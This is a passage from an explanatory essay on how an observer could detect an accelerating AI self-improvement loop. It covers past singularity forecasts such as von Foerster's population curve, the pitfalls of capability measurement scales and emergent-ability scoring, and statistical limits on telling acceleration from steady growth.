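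Korotayev takes the agreement between two independent lists as evidence of a real law of evolution, but the lists may also agree because people remember recent events in more detail. On average, each milestone on Modis's list is 2.25 times as long ago as the next one. An event *a* years ago is therefore followed by another about 0.56*a* years later, which is a rate of 1.8/*a* events per year. A list with this spacing always produces a hyperbola that becomes infinite near the date when the list was written. History may really have had this rhythm, but Franklin might have listed many more events from the eighteenth century. Modis and Panov both looked back from around the year 2000, and using different books would not remove a bias that comes from when they wrote.

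An S-curve does have something like a knee, because its ceiling gives it a natural scale. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis places the knee roughly where the S-curve begins to fall below the matching exponential, so it marks the start of a slowdown. In the logistic equation, the growth rate is 10% below its starting value when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and the quantity can then grow only another tenfold.

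### Rising growth rates that did not last

An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so only a change in its growth rate would show something new. But a growth rate can rise for centuries and then fall. The clearest case is world population, which was forecast in 1960 to become infinite by 13 November 2026. The date was partly a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. It was the birthday of the lead author, Heinz von Foerster, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The acceleration was real, though. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, von Foerster fitted the curve to 24 historical estimates. Population was then doubling about every 30 years, and the curve implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months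 by the end of 2025.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecasts of population size stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. The growth rate showed much earlier that the formula was failing. With the rounded numbers Korotayev uses, the formula predicts 5.8 billion people for 1990, about 9% more than the true figure of 5.3 billion. It predicts annual growth of 2.7% for that year, but the true rate was about 1.8%. The real growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and was already falling. In Cohen's words, von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

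In a similar test, Modis fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve to the complexity values of his milestones, and both described the past about equally well. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the bell-shaped curve predicted the next two in about 2033 and 2078. Modis considers the exponential refuted because he thinks nothing since the 1990s has been as important a milestone as the Internet or nuclear energy.

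But Modis's exponential grew by a constant factor from one milestone to the next, not from one year to the next. Each wait was a little under half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have fitted in before about 2022. Panov's list follows a similar pattern. In Dobrolyubov's formula for it, each interval is shorter than the last by a constant ratio, so the dates converge on a single moment. Modis's test therefore counts against a singularity around 2022, but provides little evidence about steady exponential growth or a later explosion. It also depends on his judgement of what counts as a milestone. He suggests that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields might qualify in 2033, but another historian might already have counted the AI systems of the 2020s.

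A forecast can also look right by accident. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions one that dated a singularity in economic growth to 2005. This was close to the financial crisis of 2008, but essentially by coincidence.

### Can complexity be measured?

The argument so far has assumed that the observer has a suitable number to plot, but complexity is a poor choice. Its formal definitions come from the study of information, and *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) compares several of them using a cup of coffee with cream. The cup is easy to describe when the cream sits on top and when the liquids have mixed completely, and complicated only in between, when the cream forms tendrils. A good measure of complexity should therefore be low for simple order and pure randomness, and high for what lies between them.

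Shannon entropy fails this test. It measures how unpredictable the output of a random process is, as the average number of random bits needed to produce one sample. A language model that picked each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write gibberish, yet its entropy would be 16.6 bits per token, the highest possible for that vocabulary. Training moves a model away from this state and lowers its entropy, so an observer who waited for entropy to rise would miss the improvement.

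The Kolmogorov complexity of a single string of digits, such as the file that holds a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the string. A million ones have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million random digits have very high Kolmogorov complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. But Aaronson points out in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that a random string is also among the least interesting, since "it's random" tells you almost everything worth knowing about it.

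No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Researchers often use the size of a compressed file instead, but this estimate can be badly wrong. Before training, a network's weights are usually random-looking numbers that a short program generated from a starting number, or seed. Compression software cannot find that program, so its estimate of the network's complexity is near the maximum even though the network can't do anything yet.

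Watching for growth in complexity can also miss a gain in capability, as it would have with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself. If its computers repeated every calculation exactly, the training code and a seed would be enough to recreate its weights. Their Kolmogorov complexity therefore stayed low while the program became better than any human player.

Logical depth suits the proposal better. It is roughly the time that the shortest program for a string takes to run. AlphaGo Zero's weights are probably deep, because nobody knows how to get them without a lot of computation, while a million ones and a million random digits are both shallow. But Aaronson and colleagues note that logical depth is very hard to estimate, and that short, fast programs can also produce complicated behaviour. Depth also doesn't measure usefulness, since a network that spent months learning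 a pointless task could be as deep as one that spent months learning medicine.

Parameter count, the number of weights in a network, and training compute, the total number of calculations used in training, are much easier to obtain. Both are closer to measures of what developers put in than of what the resulting system can do. In 2021 the AI company DeepMind presented Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The next year it presented Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text. The two models used about the same training compute, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla about 67.5%.

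Parameter count fell by three quarters between the two models, and so did the size of the uncompressed file at the same numerical precision. Training compute hardly changed, but capability rose. An observer who tracked only parameters or compute would therefore have missed the improvement. It came from dividing the same compute better between the size of the model and the amount of training text, which is the kind of software improvement that a self-improving AI might make.

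Other proposed measures are less directly related to capability. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) lists quantities that different authors expect to accelerate, including energy rate density, the flow of energy through each gram of a system. A chip that did the same work with half the power would score lower on that measure, even though it would be a better chip. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to several AI-related measures and concluded that only the number of papers about "emergence", a measure of human attention, was really curving upwards. An alarm based on that number would go off when excitement about AI grew, whether or not the excitement was justified.

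### A repaired version of the proposal

The idea of a phase transition is worth keeping, but the observer should measure software efficiency, the A in the growth equation, instead of complexity, and should not treat exponential growth as the sign of a transition. Software efficiency would have risen between Gopher and Chinchilla. The observer should also record the growth of research staff, chips and spending, because these correspond to the infected travellers.

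The change to look for is a doubling time that keeps shrinking although staff, chips and spending grow no faster than before. In the fully automated loop, the percentage growth rate is g = cA^ε. Differentiating it gives

dg/dt = εg²

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, so it changes by −ε ln 2 per unit of time. In the worked example, where ε is 0.39, the doubling time would shrink by about eight days every month. In the fading example, where r is 0.7, it would grow by about six days every month. Training delays would make the real curve rougher and slower, but the doubling time would still change in the same direction.

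| Doubling time of software efficiency | Growth of staff, chips and spending | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Steady | Ordinary exponential progress, at whatever speed |
| Drops once, then stays constant | Steady | A single jump in research speed, perhaps from automation |
| Keeps shrinking | Speeding up | Rising investment, possibly with help from AI |
| Keeps shrinking | Steady | A loop that is accelerating, at least for now |
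| Keeps growing | Steady | Ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI can make up for it |

A doubling time that drops once and then holds steady could still satisfy some definitions of an intelligence explosion, but it would not mean that r had crossed 1. Even a doubling time that shrinks for years could stop shrinking, as it did for world population, so observers would also need to be able to switch the alarm off.

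The repaired version should also include the advance commitments Runchey demands. Before looking at new data, the observer should write down which results the efficiency measure uses, how many successive doublings must get shorter, and what would count as a failed prediction. Otherwise, the observer could too easily search through many measures and report one that happens to curve upwards. Runchey did not fit a phase-transition model to METR's time horizons, because the series was too short for a model with seven adjustable numbers.

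Tracking AI's share of research effort, s, could give a warning before the doubling time begins to shrink. The critical share is 1/r, and r is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for the critical share in language models runs from 31% to 94%. By their estimate for OpenAI, even complete automation would fall just short of the critical share.

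## How the choice of scale can create or hide a takeoff

An observer can only detect a shrinking doubling time on a scale where doubling means something. A ranking of AI systems from worst to best has no doubling time until someone assigns each system a number. The same progress can look like a straight line, an exponential or a hyperbola, depending on how they assign the numbers.

### Ranks and numbers

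Suppose four AI systems come out in successive years, and each beats the one before on every test. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe this ranking correctly, but so do 1, 2, 4 and 8, or 1, 10, 11 and 12. Growth is linear in the first list and exponential in the second, while the third has one big jump followed by small gains.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies a standard classification of scales to AI. An ordinal scale, such as a leaderboard, gives only the order. An interval scale also gives the sizes of the gaps, but its zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. A ratio scale, such as training time or energy use, has a true zero. Percentage growth and doubling times are meaningful only on a ratio scale.

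Moving a scale's arbitrary zero can create a false alarm by making steady exponential growth seem to accelerate. If a score doubles every year, from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, adding 100 to every value gives 102, 104, 108 and 116. Yearly growth then rises from 2% to 3.8% and 7.4%, instead of staying at 100%.

### Chess ratings and capability indices

Elo ratings compare the strength of chess players. As Ord explains, a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their basic numbers. With the usual constants, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The table, which leaves out draws, shows a program that gains 100 points a year while its opponent never improves.

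| Year | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo lead | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Odds of winning | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Games won | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

All three rows describe the same games. Progress is linear in Elo points, exponential in the odds of winning, and seems to level off in the share of games won. Ord complains that papers contrast "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, when they could equally call the chess progress exponential. There may be no fact about which scale is the natural one.

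Combined indices of AI capability raise the same problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It predicts a system's score on a benchmark from the system's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

score / (1 − score) = e^(α(C − D))

The left side is the odds of a correct answer, so each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by a constant factor. The index is therefore a logarithmic scale, much like Elo. The best models improved roughly linearly on it, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula, horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58), that converts the index into METR's time horizon. By that formula, the same linear trend multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year, doubling it about every four months. A report of linear progress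 on the index and a report of exponential progress in time horizons may therefore describe the same trend.

### Reliability near 100%

A measure based on the length of tasks can create a takeoff out of very ordinary progress. Suppose a task has n steps, an AI system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The system then succeeds with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the 50% task length:

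n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps, a tenfold increase from a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, so task length can grow exponentially while accuracy barely rises.

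Now let the errors fall steadily to zero, with accuracy rising by one percentage point a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% task length (steps) | 14 | 17 | 23 | 34 | 69 | infinite |

Task length grows by 26% in the first year, then by 34%, 51% and 101%, and becomes infinite in year 5. The system has gone from very reliable to perfectly reliable, which is useful but not mysterious. However, an observer who plotted only the bottom row would report a singularity.

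Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates he used. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

METR's time horizon could produce a coordinate singularity too. If the horizon became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at tasks of any length of the kinds METR tests. It might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

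The simple formula assumes that the error rate stays constant during a task, but in real systems it can rise or fall. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, kept fewer than half of its totals correct through all 15 turns. Errors became more frequent partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

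On METR's tasks, failure seems to become less likely as a task goes on. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the chance of failure is constant for every minute of human working time. He gave up that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. The two approaches give very different horizons at high success rates. For a system with a 50% horizon of two hours, the constant rate implies a 99% horizon of a little under two minutes, while Hamilton's typical figures imply about six seconds. METR's own curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's, and the data don't show which is right.

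The required success rate is therefore also part of the scale. Raising it from 50% to 80% made almost no difference to the growth rate in METR's original data, where the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. But this may not hold at 99%, the sort of reliability that much useful work requires.

### What survives a change of scale

Ord offers a partial solution. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. Elo ratings and the odds of winning are similar in this sense, but accuracy and task length are not, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Singular growth remains singular after a switch to any similar measure, just as it does after taking a logarithm, and it still reaches infinity on the same date.

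Super-exponential growth, however, can disappear when the scale changes. If the odds of winning grew doubly exponentially, Elo ratings would grow only exponentially. Two observers of the same games would then disagree about whether progress was super-exponential if one measured odds and the other measured Elo.

Even the result about singular growth helps little in practice, because real data stop long before infinity. Any finite list of rising scores fits a straight line on one measure and a hyperbola on a similar one. For example, scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 lie on a straight line. If the observer relabels them 3, 4, 6 and 12, they lie exactly on a hyperbola that becomes infinite one step later. Both scales can continue upwards without limit, so they are similar, and the four results cannot show which one to trust. (Generation times avoid this problem, because the observer measures them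 with a clock.)

The observer also has to know whether the chosen measure reflects the capability that matters. Ord points out that AI efficiency could in theory become infinite while broader ability levelled off. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and unlimited computing power might not help with work that no program can grade.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

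Researchers have argued for years about whether one kind of sudden change in AI comes from the models or from the scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and described the change as a phase transition. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. On the MMLU exam, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

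*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises in equal steps from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then goes from 0.03% to 1%, 8%, 33% and 100%, which looks like a takeoff.

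"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of score creates sudden jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition problems. Scoring how much of each answer was wrong, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, turned the jumps into gradual slopes. Under the strict marking but with many more problems, even the small models got some answers right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two kinds of score, both of which give full marks or none. The paper also produced new "emergent abilities" in image models by choosing a harsher score.

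Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact matching may make gradual gains look like emergence, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that loss improved while the scores were still flat. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, since it doesn't account for sudden gains in the quality of a model's intermediate steps.

Later work supports them on that point. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the probability the models gave to the right answer followed the same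 pattern, so marking answers simply right or wrong cannot have caused the threshold there.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that sudden jumps can come from random variation between training runs, an explanation neither side had proposed. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could add numbers longer than any in training and another that could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Researchers who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden jump if one model fell in the failing group and the next larger one fell in the successful group. The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of correct answers.

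*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and between model sizes. In the experiments, altering a handful of attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens, could also make an ability appear early. This suggests that a small internal change can produce a visible jump.

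Whether a curve contains a jump also depends on how a jump is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula that compares the total gain with the typical gain per step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four successively larger models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula gives them an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

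A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported leaps but not all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. Observers of takeoff should avoid relying on a single skill, because a sudden gain might come from strict marking or from one lucky training run, and even a real jump in the ability to add numbers would not mean that AI research had sped up. Strict marking is still useful, because a person who needs a correct sum gains nothing from four right digits out of five.

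### Ceilings, narrow tests and combined indices

A benchmark with a maximum score can make steady progress look like a takeoff, and it can also hide a real takeoff. Suppose capability rises by the same amount every year in the model of Ho and colleagues. The score on one benchmark might then run 1%, 5%, 18%, 50%, 82%, 95%, 99%. It more than doubles every year until it reaches 50%, then levels off, even though capability rises steadily throughout. The real limits may also differ from 0% and 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can put a perfect score out of reach. Several benchmarks may also reach their limits in quick succession because they were about equally hard, so this doesn't prove that progress has sped up.

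Measured time horizons also have a practical ceiling. The longest tasks in METR's test take a person about 16 hours, and METR says the test cannot measure horizons beyond that. It therefore could not distinguish an AI system that could do a month's work from one that could do a year's. The test's tasks are also narrow in some ways. According to Ord's half-life paper, a program can score all of them, and none requires dealing with other agents.

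Ho and colleagues avoid the ceilings of single benchmarks by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one index. But the result depends on which benchmarks they include. For instance, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice. The index also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

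Scoring systems with a single number also means assuming that they differ only in overall capability. In the data, Claude models tended to do better than their index scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, and Gemini models showed the reverse. Perrier warns that when each of two systems is better than the other at some tasks, there may be no single scale on which to place them. If every company suddenly concentrated on coding, an index with many coding tests would rise faster even if progress elsewhere slowed.

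### What a usable measure needs

A measure meant to show a takeoff should have a true zero and a unit the observer did not invent. Dollars, hours of human work and the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance all qualify. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that AI evaluation should generally aim for ratio scales, and it rates test questions by how much of each ability they demand, starting from none. However, the ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the steps between them are not necessarily equal.

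The quantity must also be one whose doubling doubles the AI workforce, because the threshold of 1 for the returns parameter r applies only to such a quantity. Suppose an observer recorded the square of software efficiency instead of efficiency itself. The square also has a true zero, but it doubles twice as often, so the usual method of estimating r would give twice the correct value. A fading loop with an r of 0.7 would come out at 1.4 and seem to accelerate.

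The tests need tasks well beyond what the best systems can do, and should be marked both strictly and with partial credit. They should cover enough kinds of work that a company cannot raise the result much by specialising, and the observer should fix the weight of each kind before seeing any results. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean. Using several scales also helps, because an acceleration that appears in time horizons, a combined index and the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is much harder to dismiss than one that appears in only one.

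Software efficiency meets more of these conditions than the other measures do, but it is hard to estimate precisely. Ho and colleagues calculate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. That figure is an average across three families of Llama models, for which the separate estimates were fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold.

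## How much data it takes to tell acceleration from steady growth

Even a perfect measure of software efficiency would not reveal an acceleration at once. Research results come at irregular intervals, so a few quick successes in a row could mean that the loop is speeding up or that the researchers were lucky. An observer would need to see enough improvements to make luck an unlikely explanation.

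### Improvements that arrive at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues answered this question for a simple model they call the Good process, after I. J. Good. It is a random version of the growth equation for a fully automated loop. Improvements arrive one at a time, and each multiplies capability by 1 + h. If h is 1, every improvement doubles capability, and if h is 0.1, every improvement adds 10%. The average rate at which improvements arrive is proportional to A^ε, so each one also changes the wait for the next. The natural logarithm of the arrival rate rises by the same amount every time:

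ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

If each improvement doubles capability and ε is 0.39, as in the earlier worked example, ℓ is 0.27 and the average wait falls by 24% with each improvement. If ε is zero, ℓ is also zero, so the average wait stays the same and capability grows exponentially, apart from random variation.

The waits are as irregular as those between clicks of a Geiger counter. About one in ten is shorter than a tenth of the average, and another one in ten is longer than 2.3 times the average. An observer can't detect a 24% fall in the average from a single wait, and so has to combine many.

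### The cube-root law

Li and colleagues assume ideal conditions for their observer, who knows the starting rate and ℓ, begins watching at the moment when any acceleration would begin, and sees every improvement as it arrives. The observer decides once, after n improvements, and can either raise a false alarm by mistaking steady growth for acceleration or miss a real acceleration. The best test divides the probability of each wait under acceleration by its probability under steady growth, then multiplies these ratios together.

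When ℓ is small, the number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z depends on how reliable the test has to be. If each type of error may happen at most 5% of the time, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19.

The cube root appears because later waits provide much more evidence than early ones. After k improvements, the logarithms of the arrival rates under acceleration and steady growth differ by kℓ. The evidence from the next wait is roughly proportional to the square of that difference, k²ℓ², and these squares add up to about n³ℓ²/3 over n waits. The test becomes reliable enough when n³ℓ² reaches 12z², which gives n = (12z²/ℓ²)^(1/3).

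For improvements that double capability, the formula gives 7.6, or about 8. The exact calculation by Li and colleagues gives 9, because the error is still 6.4% after eight improvements and falls to 3.3% after nine. The next table compares four sizes of improvement, all with an ε of 0.39 and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Gain per improvement | Number needed (formula) | Number needed (exact) | Growth in capability by then | Expected months until the decision | Expected months left before the singularity |
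|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 8 | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 3 | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If each improvement is a doubling, an observer can tell acceleration from steady growth only when about 9% of the original expected time remains and research is already running 11 times as fast as at the start. If each improvement is 10%, about a third of the time remains at that point and research is running three times as fast. Smaller improvements give more warning because the same amount of progress produces more data points.

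It is hard to say which row comes closest to real AI research, which mixes many small adjustments with a few large advances. Li and colleagues treat the size of an improvement as a free parameter with no direct counterpart in the data. Even counting improvements is difficult. They mention a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. An observer could count 722, 719 or 372 new ideas.

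### Why a real observer needs more

A real observer has to estimate the starting rate from the same data. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that this takes about 1.59 times as many improvements. The formula then gives about 12 doublings instead of 8, which leaves roughly three weeks. For 10% improvements, it gives about 45 instead of 29, which leaves about three months.

Existing baselines for AI are imprecise. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on the combined scale of Ho and colleagues, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The top of that interval is 49% above the bottom, while a full doubling of software quality in the worked example raises the growth rate by only 31%. Ho and colleagues also extended the trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. A 30-week horizon on that date would therefore be compatible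 with no acceleration.

The choice of baseline period also affects whether an observer detects acceleration. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a three-step check on automated AI research. The steps are to measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and see whether a new model breaks it. Suppose an observer updates the baseline after every doubling and flags acceleration only if the next doubling takes half as long. No doubling in the worked example shortens by that much, so the observer would flag nothing while the doubling time fell from months to days. With a baseline from a fixed period, the observer would detect the change by the fourth doubling, which takes 2.0 months instead of 4.5.

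A real observer also doesn't know when the acceleration will start. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. One common method keeps a running score that rises when improvements come sooner than the steady rate predicts and falls when they come later. The score never drops below zero, so a long period of steady growth can't cancel out later evidence of acceleration. The alarm sounds when the score passes a chosen level. Raising that level makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of a real acceleration. A long record of steady growth does help the observer estimate the steady rate.

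The 5% error rate applies to a single decision. An observer who ran a new test on separate data every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during a year of steady growth. Repeated tests on one growing record overlap, so their errors accumulate more slowly than those of separate tests. By the formula, a stricter test that cuts both errors from 5% to 0.1% needs only about 50% more improvements. But when the improvements are doublings, that means about four more, which take up about two thirds of the expected time that was left.

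No test with a fixed number of observations can catch every acceleration, because ℓ could be arbitrarily close to zero. If ε were 0.01, the formula would require 88 doublings, or growth in capability by a factor of about 3 × 10^26. A loop that weak would speed up by only 7% over its first ten doublings, so failing to detect it sooner matters less than it seems to. The observer has to decide in advance how weak an acceleration is worth detecting.

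Delay is a more serious problem. If a company uses each improvement internally for three months before outsiders learn of it, the outsiders would reach their decision after the expected date of the singularity in the doubling case, and about two and a half months before it in the 10% case.

The Good process simplifies real research by keeping its exponent ε fixed, treating every improvement as positive and independent of the others, and leaving out shortages of computing power or data. Li and colleagues show that no summary of the same record of improvements, such as a smoothed graph or a cleverer statistic, can beat their limit. But the limit doesn't apply to an observer with other kinds of evidence. Someone who could see how much of a company's research was being done by AI, or who had measured the returns to research in an experiment, might recognise an accelerating loop before it could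 be detected from the timing of improvements.

### Forecasting the date

Even after recognising an acceleration, an observer who knows every parameter of the model can predict only roughly when it will end. In the doubling case, the expected time to the singularity is 19 months at the start, with a 5% to 95% range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. After nine doublings, the expected time left is 1.7 months, with a range of 0.85 to 2.8. Both ranges run from about half the expected time to 1.7 times it, so the uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to the time left.

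Li and colleagues prove that, at every moment before the singularity, the expected time left is 4.22 times the current expected doubling time. While the observer waits for the next improvement, the expected time left doesn't change, so the forecast date moves one day later every day. When an improvement arrives, the forecast date jumps earlier.

Smaller improvements also make the date more predictable. If each adds only 1%, random variation largely averages out, and the initial range narrows to 15.5–17.9 months. Improvements of unequal size make the date less predictable than equal ones with the same average timing.

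Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity. In the doubling case, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The worked example begins with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a government that started on the first day would have less than a 95% chance of finishing in time.

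Uncertainty about ε can make the average time to the singularity infinite, even though the singularity is certain for every positive ε. When improvements are small, the time is close to 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate. At the pace of the worked example, an ε of 0.39 gives about 17 months, 0.039 gives 14 years and 0.0039 gives 139 years. If ε is equally likely to take any value just above zero, it is a tenth as likely to lie between 0.0039 and 0.039 as between 0.039 and 0.39, but the waits in the lower band are ten times as long. The two bands therefore add the same amount to the average wait. Each further tenfold band down adds that amount again, and there are infinitely many such bands, so the average is infinite.

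The median is still finite. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a spread of values for r that matches the earlier 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094 and gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. A forecaster should give a median or the probability for a particular date, because an average would be meaningless.

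### Von Foerster's date

A more direct way to get a date is to fit a curve that contains a singularity to past growth. The best-known attempt is the world population forecast by Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. They reasoned that animals compete harder as their numbers grow, but that people can communicate and work together, so a larger population might grow faster. This led them to a nearly perfect hyperbola:

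N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

N is world population and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. The curve's typical error was about 7% across estimates going back to the time of Christ.

They considered the forecast a modest extrapolation, extending only 4% in time beyond their last observation. But population on the fitted curve had doubled fewer than five times over the whole period of the data, and it would have to double infinitely many times between 1958 and the singularity.

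They also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date by applying the same formula to the population estimates of their own time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, while the margin in 1960 was about 10. The error is about a quarter of the time left for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about 15% for Napoleon and 1960. As in the Good process, relative precision improved far more slowly than precision in years. But these figures measure only how well each ruler's forecast would have agreed with the 1960 one, since there was no actual event to check them against.

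The predicted date, 13 November 2026, passed with world population a little above 8 billion, as Gibbs reported. The formal margin of error of five and a half years extends into 2032, but even with the singularity at the end of that margin and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives a current world population of about 33 billion. The margin covered only uncertainty about the date, assuming that growth would keep following a hyperbola, and population left that curve in the 1990s.

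In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that von Foerster never believed in the predicted date and expected some limit or control to intervene. The 1960 paper supports this reading. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote in its subtitle that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and they called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady, which would have required birth rates to fall by about half. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. The 1960 paper correctly described an acceleration that was about to end. A forecast of a singularity in AI could fail in the same way if companies or governments slowed AI development.

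### Log-periodic precursors

Another method looks for a characteristic rhythm on the way to the singularity. The physicist Didier Sornette developed it to predict crashes in financial markets, and Runchey proposes applying it to AI. The usual formula is

H(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + D(t_c − t)^m × cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

In Runchey's version, H is the logarithm of METR's time horizon, t_c is the critical date, and A, B and D are constants chosen to fit the data. If m is 1 and D is zero, H follows a straight line and the time horizon grows exponentially. If m is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates towards t_c. The growth rate of H becomes infinite at t_c, but H itself reaches the finite value A, so the time horizon is still finite there, contrary to Runchey's interpretation.

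The cosine adds waves that come faster and faster. They are called log-periodic because they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left until the critical date. ω sets the spacing and φ sets the starting point. For market crashes, Runchey reports that ω is usually about 6 to 8. At those values, each wave begins with 35% to 46% as much time left as the previous one did. If one wave began 20 months before the critical date, the next would begin seven to nine months before it.

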